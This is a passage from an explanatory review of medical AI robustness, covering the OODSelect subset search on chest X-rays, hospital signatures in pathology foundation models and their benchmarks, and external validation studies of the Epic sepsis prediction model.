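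This account explains why standard training so often performs best, without assuming that it avoids shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks still show a strong positive correlation between accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere, which should not appear when their condition holds. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and that some critical situations need more protection against spurious correlations.

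However, a benchmark without the line does not necessarily test for shortcuts, since plain noise can also destroy the line. A benchmark can also be useless for studying shortcuts and still be a fair sample of the hospitals where a model will be used. If most moves between hospitals resemble the second row, a developer who wants the highest average accuracy should keep the shortcut. The argument matters most for the hospitals in the bottom two rows, and nobody knows how common they are. The version of the paper presented at ICLR 2026 suggests building new benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can abruptly change these links.

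### Searching for the images behind the average

The rows of the table could also describe different patients at one hospital. The shortcut might work for most of them and fail for the rest, with the average hiding the failure, as it did for patients without chest drains. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups without knowing in advance what distinguishes them. It works as follows:

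1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out images from the same sources.
2. Run every model on every outside image and record in a table whether it was right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Fix the number of outside images to select, S.
4. Find the S images for which the correlation between the models' home accuracy and their accuracy on the selected images is as low as possible.

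Trying every possible selection would take far too long. The researchers therefore give each image a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and in practice the weights end up near 0 or 1. Both accuracies are on the probit scale.

For chest X-rays, the task was to tell images with any abnormal finding from those without one. The team trained 1,800 models on four public collections (CheXpert, the NIH images, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam) and used 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, as the outside data. Over all these images the correlation was about 0.86, a clear case of accuracy on the line. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the team's graph shows a correlation of −0.60, but their results table shows −0.46 for a subset of that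 size.

The table below shows how the correlation changed with the size of the selection. It also includes two controls, a random selection of images and a selection of the images that the models most often got wrong.

| Images selected | OODSelect | Random | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 (10%) | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 40,000 (56%) | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
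| 60,000 (84%) | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The researchers compared the selected subset with the full set of outside images. The share without any finding was nearly the same (39% against 38%), so the method had not simply picked out one of the two classes. Pleural conditions outside the main categories were more common in the subset (68% against 61%), and the shares also differed for sex, race and support devices such as tubes. The researchers conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged central chest shadow. The difference of seven percentage points in pleural conditions supports this only modestly. Measuring each model's accuracy on the pleural patients alone would be a more direct test.

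The results for Camelyon17 are mixed. The team held out two hospitals, which they number 4 and 5. Judging by the patch counts, these are not the two that Koh and colleagues held out. At hospital 4, the correlation was 0.99 on all 129,838 patches and −0.54 on a subset of 35,000. At hospital 5, it was 0.80 on all 146,722 patches and −0.62 on a subset of 60,000. But a few extreme models can dominate an ordinary correlation. They have less effect on a rank correlation, which uses only the models' order, and on the hospital 5 subset the rank correlation was +0.28. The researchers write that their conclusions do not change when they use ranks, which is true for the chest X-rays but not for this subset.

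### What a subset chosen for reversal can prove

With enough images to choose from, an algorithm designed to find a negative correlation could produce one by exploiting accidental mistakes by particular models. To guard against this, the researchers divided the models at random, using 60% to select the images, 20% to choose the best configuration, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Models that had played no part in the selection would not repeat those accidental mistakes. In a stricter version, the models used for selection and for testing came from different families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. The conclusion still held, although the strength of the correlation changed.

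The random control shows that shrinking the set of images does not by itself reverse the relation. The other control tests whether the selected images are merely hard. It rules this out less clearly at small sizes, where the correlation on the most-missed X-rays reached −0.44, although the researchers describe these correlations as near zero. At 55,000 images, selecting for difficulty left the correlation at 0.84. The search also does not always succeed. On PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest subset that met the threshold for a negative correlation contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

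Better models therefore do systematically worse on some images, but it is less clear how many. Suppose that, out of 100 images, a strong model gets right 15 that a weak model got wrong, gets wrong 10 that the weak model got right, and matches the weak model on the other 75. The strong model is better overall. But if six of those 15 images are removed, it gets one fewer right than the weak model on the remaining 94. It is then worse on a subset that contains 94% of the data, even though it did worse on only 10 images. A large subset found by OODSelect can likewise include many images on which the models hardly differ, so its size does not show how many patients the better model harms.

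Label errors could also cause a negative correlation. A better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, so a set with many mislabeled images will show a negative correlation even without a shortcut. Selecting the images that most models get wrong does not fully rule this out, because weak models may agree with some of the wrong labels. However, among vision-language models that had received no training for the task, home accuracy and accuracy on the selected X-rays had a correlation of 0.94. This counts against label errors as the whole explanation, because wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores here too. The researchers do not take this result as evidence that such models are robust, since both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to them, or both may have been in their training data.

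In one version of the abstract, the researchers write that the positive overall correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the conference abstract they write only that it "can be" one.

### Whether the best model becomes the worst

In the press summary, Jarvis's MIT news article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi makes the stronger claim that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets in each benchmark with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, from 6 percent for PACS to 75 percent for the chest X-rays.

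A correlation of −0.3 is only a weak tendency for models that are more accurate at home to do worse elsewhere, and the best model at home could still rank in the middle. But on a subset of 40,000 chest X-rays, 56% of the total, the rank correlation was −0.98, so the order of the models was almost completely reversed. A rank correlation does not measure how far apart the models were, so the last could be twenty percentage points behind the first, or only one.

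Across all the Boston X-rays, the models that were better at home still tended to get more images right, so these results give developers no reason to choose a model with a lower home score. But the gain is an average, and some patients may be worse off. To find them, OODSelect needs many trained models and a correct label for every outside image, which a hospital deciding whether to buy a single product will not have. The researchers have released their selected subsets, so developers can at least test new models on those images.

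## Foundation models and the hospital signature

Most of the networks described so far learned one kind of diagnosis from labelled images. Foundation models are first trained on a much larger and more varied collection. If that collection covers many hospitals, scanners and stains, a model might learn to ignore the differences between them. Pathology is a good field for testing this because developers have released more than twenty tissue models, and several teams have compared them on the same images.

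### From a tissue slide to a prediction

A digitised tissue slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small square patches, often 224 pixels wide. The foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in Phikon and 2,560 in Virchow2. Pre-training uses no diagnoses. In the most common method, DINOv2, the model receives differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image and learns to give them similar embeddings.

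Developers then usually freeze the model and train a small classifier on the embeddings of labelled patches. The classifier may be a logistic regression or a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new patch the most common label among the k training patches whose embeddings are most similar to its own. To diagnose a whole slide, another small network weights the patches and combines them.

Two crops of one patch show the same tissue, but they also share a stain and a scanner, whose effects recolouring only partly hides. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026) that pre-training rewards a model for capturing any recurring structure, so it encodes technical traces along with biology. If cancer is more common in some hospitals' slides than in others', the small classifier can use those traces as a shortcut.

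The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public archives, holds slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the code alone reveals the cancer. A hospital that contributed two kinds of cancer has two codes, so developers who split the archive by code can still put slides from one hospital in both the training and test sets.

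### Ten models and five hospitals

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) chose five cancer types and five TCGA contributors that overlapped, to separate hospital from cancer type. Of the 25 combinations, 20 had slides. The researchers took ten slides for each of these 20 and ten patches from each slide, 2,000 patches in all. By January 2025 they had tested ten public foundation models on the patches, plus SRA, a smaller model designed to be robust. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regressions trained on the embeddings of seven of these models.

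| Model | Cancer type | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| Virchow2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| H-optimus-0 | 76.7% | 94.8% |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 71.1% | 93.4% |
| SRA | 48.6% | 69.2% |

Logistic regression on each model's features predicted the hospital more accurately than the cancer type. With a nearest-neighbour rule, the same was true for every model except Virchow2. SRA's features gave the least accurate predictions of the hospital, but also by far the least accurate predictions of the cancer type.

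Models that were better at identifying the hospital tended to be better at identifying the cancer type, so de Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the accuracy on cancer types comes from recognising the hospital. But in these data, a classifier that knew only the hospital would get the cancer type right about 25% of the time, no more often than one that always answered "breast". Recognising individual slides may contribute more to the accuracy. All ten patches from a slide share a hospital and a cancer type, and the paper does not mention keeping them in the same fold during cross-validation, so a model that recognised slides could do well on both tasks.

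Misclassified patches are better evidence of a hospital signature, because similarity between patches from the same slide cannot explain the errors. The nearest-neighbour rule names the wrong cancer when patches of that type outvote the others, and those patches must come from a different slide. The researchers checked which hospitals these misleading patches came from, using breast and colon cancer, which all five hospitals had supplied. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of the misleading patches would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 the closest misleading neighbours came from the same hospital in more than 95% of cases.

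A logistic regression could in principle ignore the numbers that carry the hospital signature, but De Jong and colleagues found that it tended to fail on the same patches that the nearest-neighbour rule got wrong because of the hospital. This is weaker evidence, since patches that are hard to classify for other reasons would also cause both methods to fail.

### Two indices with one name

The same paper introduced the Robustness Index, which compares the influence of biology and hospital on a model's embeddings. For each patch, the researchers found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its hospital. The index is the total number of cancer-type matches across all patches divided by the total number of hospital matches. A value above 1 means that biology has more influence than the hospital. Only Virchow2 scored above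 1, with 1.2.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, then released a larger benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its main measure is also called the robustness index, but the formula is different. Let SS be the number of neighbours with the same class and the same hospital, SO the number with the same class from another hospital, and OS the number with another class from the same hospital. Then

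January 2025 index = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS)

PathoROB index = SO / (SO + OS)

The PathoROB index runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means biology and hospital have equal weight. On the older index, a score of 1 means equal weight, and scores can go higher. In its inventors' data, a model that sorted cancers perfectly and ignored hospitals would score only about 4, not tend to infinity as they write that an ideal model would, because about a quarter of each patch's neighbours would still come from its own hospital by chance.

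Suppose that of 100 neighbours, 40 share both class and hospital, 15 share only the class and 25 share only the hospital. The older index is 55/65, or 0.85, which suggests that class and hospital matter almost equally. The PathoROB index is 15/40, or 0.38, which clearly indicates that hospital matters more. The PathoROB index is lower because it leaves out neighbours that share both properties, including those from the same slide, which pull the older index towards 1.

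The next table gives both indices for four models. The PathoROB values are averages over three datasets, measured by Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*.

| Model | January 2025 index (level at 1) | PathoROB index (level at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.20 | 0.86 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

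UNI2-h's scores of 0.93 and 0.76 are on different scales, so the lower number doesn't mean the model became less robust. A score of 0.93 on the first scale means the hospital signature slightly outweighs biology, while 0.76 on the second means biology clearly outweighs the hospital signature. This isn't evidence of improvement either, because the same model was tested on different images.

### What PathoROB found

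*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where much of the work took place, reported in June 2026 that a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. BIFOLD also described a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

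Kömen and colleagues also tried stain normalisation and batch correction, two repairs that leave the foundation model unchanged. Batch correction, a technique from genomics, adjusts the embeddings to remove systematic differences between hospitals. These repairs, and choosing a more robust model, considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors. But Ebbert and Della Corte note in their summary of the study that even the two repairs together did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

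Grisi and colleagues, from Radboud University Medical Center, object that the index counts a patch only if its nearest few neighbours include one of type SO or OS. On the Camelyon lymph-node images, only 10% to 46% of patches did, depending on the model, so the index compares models on different patches. They propose a measure that covers every patch by finding its five nearest neighbours of each type, however far away, and comparing their average distances. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if tissue of the same class from another hospital is closer than tissue of another class from the same hospital.

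On Camelyon, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive median. The new measure ranked the models much as the PathoROB index had (rank correlation 0.95), so the flaw in the counting had not greatly distorted the ranking, but it had hidden the variation between patches. Even for Virchow2, one of the two models with the highest median, 12.9% of patches scored zero or below, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L, which had the lowest median.

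### Whether scale removes the signature

Larger models and more training data seem to improve robustness. Ebbert and Della Corte report that PathoROB scores correlated at 0.69 with the amount of training data, and BIFOLD says that larger models trained on more diverse data did best. Virchow2 has the same architecture as Virchow but was trained on about twice as many slides (3.1 million against 1.5 million). In January 2025 its robustness index was 1.2, compared with 0.93 for Virchow.

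Still, a correlation across 20 models cannot separate the effect of more slides from that of more hospitals or newer training methods, and the correlation has many exceptions. Phikon-v2 is larger than Phikon and saw more than ten times as many patches, yet it scored no better on either index. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, was more robust to changes of stain and scanner than larger models. In an experiment described in *Contrastive fine-tuning*, researchers digitised the same slides on several scanners. Neither a model's size nor the scale of its pre-training reliably predicted its robustness, and calibration changed with the scanner even when the AUC hardly changed.

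A control in the study by Grisi and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that training on more tissue solves the problem. The control was DINOv2-B, a model trained on everyday photographs. Its median on Camelyon was 0.05, higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models. It was slightly worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue (92% against 93% to 99%). Pathology pre-training had therefore made the models better at recognising tumours, but in many of them it had strengthened the hospital signature even more.

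Outside these benchmarks, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, tested seven AI models while changing the staining and the scanner under controlled conditions. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN gave encouraging results, particularly when the researchers added a few slides with varied stains to the training data. Adding those slides demands much less of a hospital than collecting a new training set.

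*Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its three models are the most robust yet and have the best combination of robustness and accuracy. The Berlin company Aignostics helped to create both Atlas 2 and the PathoROB benchmark. PathoROB is public, so others can check the claim, but a high score will mean less as more developers design their models with the benchmark in mind.

### Nine slides from one hospital

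A signature can also identify something smaller than a hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte built PANDA-PLUS-Bench from nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient at Radboud. The task was to sort patches of the slides into benign tissue and the Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. The difference between pattern 3 and pattern 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only has regular check-ups.

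The researchers tested seven foundation models with a nearest-neighbour rule. When training and test patches came from the same slide, accuracy was 72% to 80%. When they trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth, accuracy fell to between 47% and 60%. The published patch counts imply that always answering "pattern 4" would score about 47%, so the weakest models did hardly better than that on a new patient.

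Differences between hospitals cannot explain this drop, since every slide came from the same hospital. Biology may explain part of it, because cancers of the same grade differ between patients. But the embeddings also predicted which slide a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A random split of the patches would therefore overestimate accuracy even within one hospital.

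The models that encoded the slide most strongly did not do worst on new slides. HistoEncoder, a small model trained only on prostate tissue, had the most recognisable slides (90%) and also the highest accuracy on a new slide (60%). Virchow2 was near the bottom on both measures (81% and 47%). These rankings are fragile because the data came from only nine patients, but they are a reason not to choose a model only because it encodes less about where its images came from.

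### Fine-tuning the signature away

Developers can retrain the foundation model itself instead of correcting the images or the embeddings. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv reported retraining ten models. All ten improved on PathoROB, and the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81 and Virchow2 from 0.86 to 0.92. Phikon reached only 0.63.

The researchers clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon images before and after fine-tuning, and scored how well the clusters matched the hospital and tumour labels, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Fine-tuning lowered the hospital score from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the tumour score from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the fine-tuning images came from the five Camelyon hospitals, so the model had not simply learned to ignore those hospitals.

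Much of the original signature came from the scanner. Three of the five hospitals used the same make and model of scanner, and before fine-tuning their patches formed a single cluster, while the other two hospitals each formed their own. But Grisi and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour rule could still tell all five hospitals apart almost perfectly from the same foundation model's embeddings, so the scanner does not explain the whole signature.

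Removing the signature risked removing signs of disease too, but performance on other tasks mostly improved. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The 43% gain reported in the paper's abstract appears to be the average improvement in the models' combined leaderboard ranks. A small gain in score can move a model up many places when many models have similar scores.

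Filiot and colleagues released two of the fine-tuned models but not the training procedure. *Contrastive fine-tuning* notes that, as of September 2026, their preprint had no method section and did not identify the training data, so nobody else can reproduce the result.

That paper presents an open alternative, SPECTRA. It uses PLISM, a public dataset in which researchers stained neighbouring sections of the same tissue in 13 ways and digitised each on seven scanners. The 91 resulting slides are aligned, so a location on one can be matched with the same location on the others. In each training step, the model receives 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each patch under the first, it has to find its counterpart among the 900 under the second. Leaving out some extra weights, the loss for patch i is

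−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity between patch i under the first combination and patch j under the second, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss is small if patch i is much more similar to its true counterpart than to the other 899 patches. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising these does not help the model choose between them, and it has to use the tissue instead.

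SPECTRA trains small additional components that amount to less than 5% of a model's size. It raised the PathoROB index of all seven models in the study to 0.84–0.91. The researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic. A separate test used scanners and stains that were left out of the training. Before training, the models matched an image to its counterpart from a different scanner, among 256 candidates, in 75–98% of cases. Afterwards they did so in more than 99%. With a different stain, the success rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. However, the test used the same tissue locations as the training, so it shows robustness to new scanners and stains but not to new patients.

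One cost was calibration, which got worse for several models on one set of benchmarks.

### A weaker signature and a classifier's reliance on it

A probe can identify the hospital from a model's embeddings even when the model has a high robustness index. On Camelyon, Virchow2 had an index of 0.81, yet a nearest-neighbour rule identified the hospital from its embeddings with 96% accuracy. The index measures whether biology or the hospital has the stronger influence where the two compete, so the hospital's influence can be weaker and still easy to detect.

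A logistic regression can also use a hospital signature that barely affects the distances between patches. It gives each number in the embedding its own weight, so it can amplify a small but consistent difference between hospitals if that difference predicts the label in the training data. After fine-tuning, a patch's neighbours may therefore come from a mix of hospitals while a classifier trained on the embeddings can still use the signature as a shortcut.

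The direct test of reliance on the hospital signature is to train a classifier on data that link hospital and disease, then measure how much performance it loses when the link changes. Grisi and colleagues found that models with a higher median score on their measure lost less in such tests, so the geometry of the embeddings is informative about reliance. But they compared existing models, which does not show that raising one model's score will reduce its losses by the same amount. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the PathoROB index does not directly measure how well a model performs at a new site on a specific task, such as predicting survival.

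People who train a classifier on frozen embeddings can also make the hospital signature less useful for predicting the label by balancing the labels across hospitals. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the signature completely after pre-training without introducing bias, because hospitals treat different patients and their signatures are probably entangled with real differences in disease.

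### Chest X-rays, CT scans and captions

In radiology, the choice of pre-training images can affect which shortcuts a network learns later. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet photographs with ones pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of medical scans. These networks were smaller and older than today's foundation models, but the experiment directly tested their reliance on shortcuts. The researchers added an artefact, such as a small printed tag, to a chosen share of the training images that showed disease. In the test set, they added it to all the healthy images instead.

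The two kinds of network did about equally well on images like the training data. When the link between tag and disease was strongest in training and then reversed in the lung CT scans used for testing, the AUC fell to 0.02 for ImageNet networks and 0.22 for RadImageNet networks. An AUC of 0.02 means the network ranked nearly every healthy scan above nearly every diseased one. When the artefact was a smoothing of the image too slight for people to see, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet networks but only from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet networks.

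On chest X-rays, the networks relied heavily on added noise with or without medical pre-training. RadImageNet contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images but no X-rays, and the researchers suggest that networks pre-trained on it therefore never learned to ignore this kind of noise. Broad pre-training may help only with the variations it covers. RadImageNet's advantage was smaller, about 0.12 in AUC, when the cue was the patient's sex.

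Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. A caption usually describes the disease and not the scanner, so training a model to match the two should make it less likely to encode the hospital, unless each hospital also has its own style of writing reports. BIFOLD lists vision-language models among the most robust in PathoROB. In the comparison by Grisi and colleagues, the vision-language model CONCH tied with Virchow2 for the best median on Camelyon but averaged lower on its worst tenth of patches (−0.20 against −0.11). MUSK, another vision-language model, had a median of only 0.04.

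*Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related benefit in other kinds of medical image. A standard vision transformer trained to classify breast ultrasound images could give the right diagnosis even when its strongest signals came from outside the lesion. Of three alternative kinds of pre-training, matching images to text shifted the model's attention to the lesion the most and gave the best accuracy. The text was a short description generated from each image's label, so it did not include the lesion's location and had much less information than a real radiology report. As with heatmaps centred on the lungs, a model that attends to the lesion may still be using a shortcut.

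Choosing a particular way to adapt a foundation model is not an easy fix either. Phuntsho and colleagues found no consistent ranking of freezing a model, adjusting a small part of it and retraining all of it, because the best choice varied with the task and the data. Of the 322 published studies that made controlled comparisons, 97 (30.1%) included an adapted model with independent external validation.

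A general multimodal model that answers questions about an uploaded X-ray is harder to examine. If the company provides only text answers, a hospital cannot train a probe on the model's embeddings or examine their nearest neighbours. It can still check whether the answer changes when it edits the image, for instance by swapping the side markers between a healthy and a diseased X-ray, as DeGrave and colleagues did. To test accuracy, the hospital would do better to use its own recent X-rays with confirmed diagnoses than a public collection, which may have been in the model's training data.

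## Three systems in clinical use: a sepsis alarm, retinal screening and mammography

Hospitals commonly adopt tools that predict sepsis without first testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals use one of these tools, the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems. Its first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression rather than a neural network. It adds up weighted facts from the patient's record, such as laboratory results and medication. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff see an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

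### The first version at Michigan and Houston

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on data from three sites. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their data covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, while flagging a random 18% of stays would have caught about 460.

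Doctors were already treating many of the patients whose sepsis the model missed. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts. That is a small benefit for so many interruptions, but the study did not measure whether any patient died or deteriorated because of the model.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which staff use differently from one hospital to another. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.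 The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the order predicts sepsis for much the same reason that a chest drain predicts a collapsed lung. Wong, Currey and colleagues list this input among the likely reasons for the gap between Epic's results and everyone else's, along with the labels and the model's limited ability to generalise. Nobody in these studies removed the input to measure how much the scores changed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

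The timing of the alerts fits this explanation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. When the study counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV was 7.6%. Measured over the whole hospital stay, the figures were 41.5% and 31.4%, partly because late alerts then counted as correct.

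Ostermayer and colleagues think that racial differences between their patients and those in Epic's data probably contributed to the poor results. Most of the Houston patients were Hispanic or Black. But the study did not compare the model's accuracy between racial groups, and it also used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's. The researchers could not assess how the alerts affected patients' health.

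### Differences within one hospital network

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the external tests of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This interval does not overlap with the range Epic reported. However, the 922,754 hospital stays in the pooled data come from only three studies, two in Michigan and one across nine hospitals in a single US network.

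The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across those nine hospitals. Sepsis was most common at the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs (12% of stays at each) and least common at the two with the highest (4.0% and 4.8%). Prevalence alone cannot change an AUC, so patients with sepsis must have been harder to distinguish from other patients at the hospitals where sepsis was common. Perhaps the other patients at those hospitals were also very ill and had similarly abnormal test results.

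Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, held up better than its sepsis model. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79 for the index, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. This may be partly because hospitals disagree less about whether a patient has died or moved to intensive care than about whether a patient has sepsis, but the review did not test that explanation.

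### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted facts, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues followed the new model at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. They counted 227,091 encounters, including emergency department visits that did not lead to admission. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases there.

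| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median stay in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUCs were at least roughly as high as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests, so this time the developer's claim was sound. The first version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. This comparison is fairer than one with the 0.63 from 2021, because the older study included only admitted patients. It left out people who go home from the emergency department after a few hours, who are usually easy to tell from patients with sepsis.

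Even so, between 74% and 87% of the alerts were false. The thresholds also differed so much that no site could safely have used another's. A score of 20 was above the threshold at Michigan and far below it at Emory. Some of that difference must come from local retraining, which in effect gave each site its own model.

The 60% sensitivity applies only to patients the researchers could include. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if routine blood count results are not yet available, and some patients developed sepsis within that hour. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A hospital with a slower laboratory will therefore benefit less from the same software, even if nothing is wrong with what the model has learned.

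Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan, which treats more complicated patients. Four sites are too few to rule out other explanations.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it reports tests of one locally trained model throughout the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The model's AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Two hospitals with different mixtures of these patients would have different overall AUCs even if the model worked equally well at both hospitals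 in each kind of unit.

### How the definition and the method of scoring change the result

Dutta and colleagues also evaluated the model against three standard definitions of sepsis, using the same patients and scores each time. The AUC for whole encounters was 0.94 with the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospital quality, 0.89 with the one common in research and 0.85 with the one the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance. Changing the definition shifted the AUC by up to 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. Relabelling the veterans' chest X-rays had a similar effect on the pneumonia network.

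The model's usefulness to a doctor also depends on what the doctor already knows. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis, the AUC with the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. At the four health systems, keeping only the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. The second version appears to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the first did, but the Massachusetts result is a reason to check this locally.

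The model scores each patient many times, which further complicates its evaluation. Researchers usually reduce these scores to one per stay, and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* how much this can inflate an alarm's measured performance. They ran the second version, without local training, at three hospitals near Boston. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one.

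They then repeated the test at each hour after admission, taking every patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. The first method had left out false alerts that came long before a patient developed sepsis. It also gave patients without sepsis little time to set off a false alert, since half of them stayed for less than five hours.

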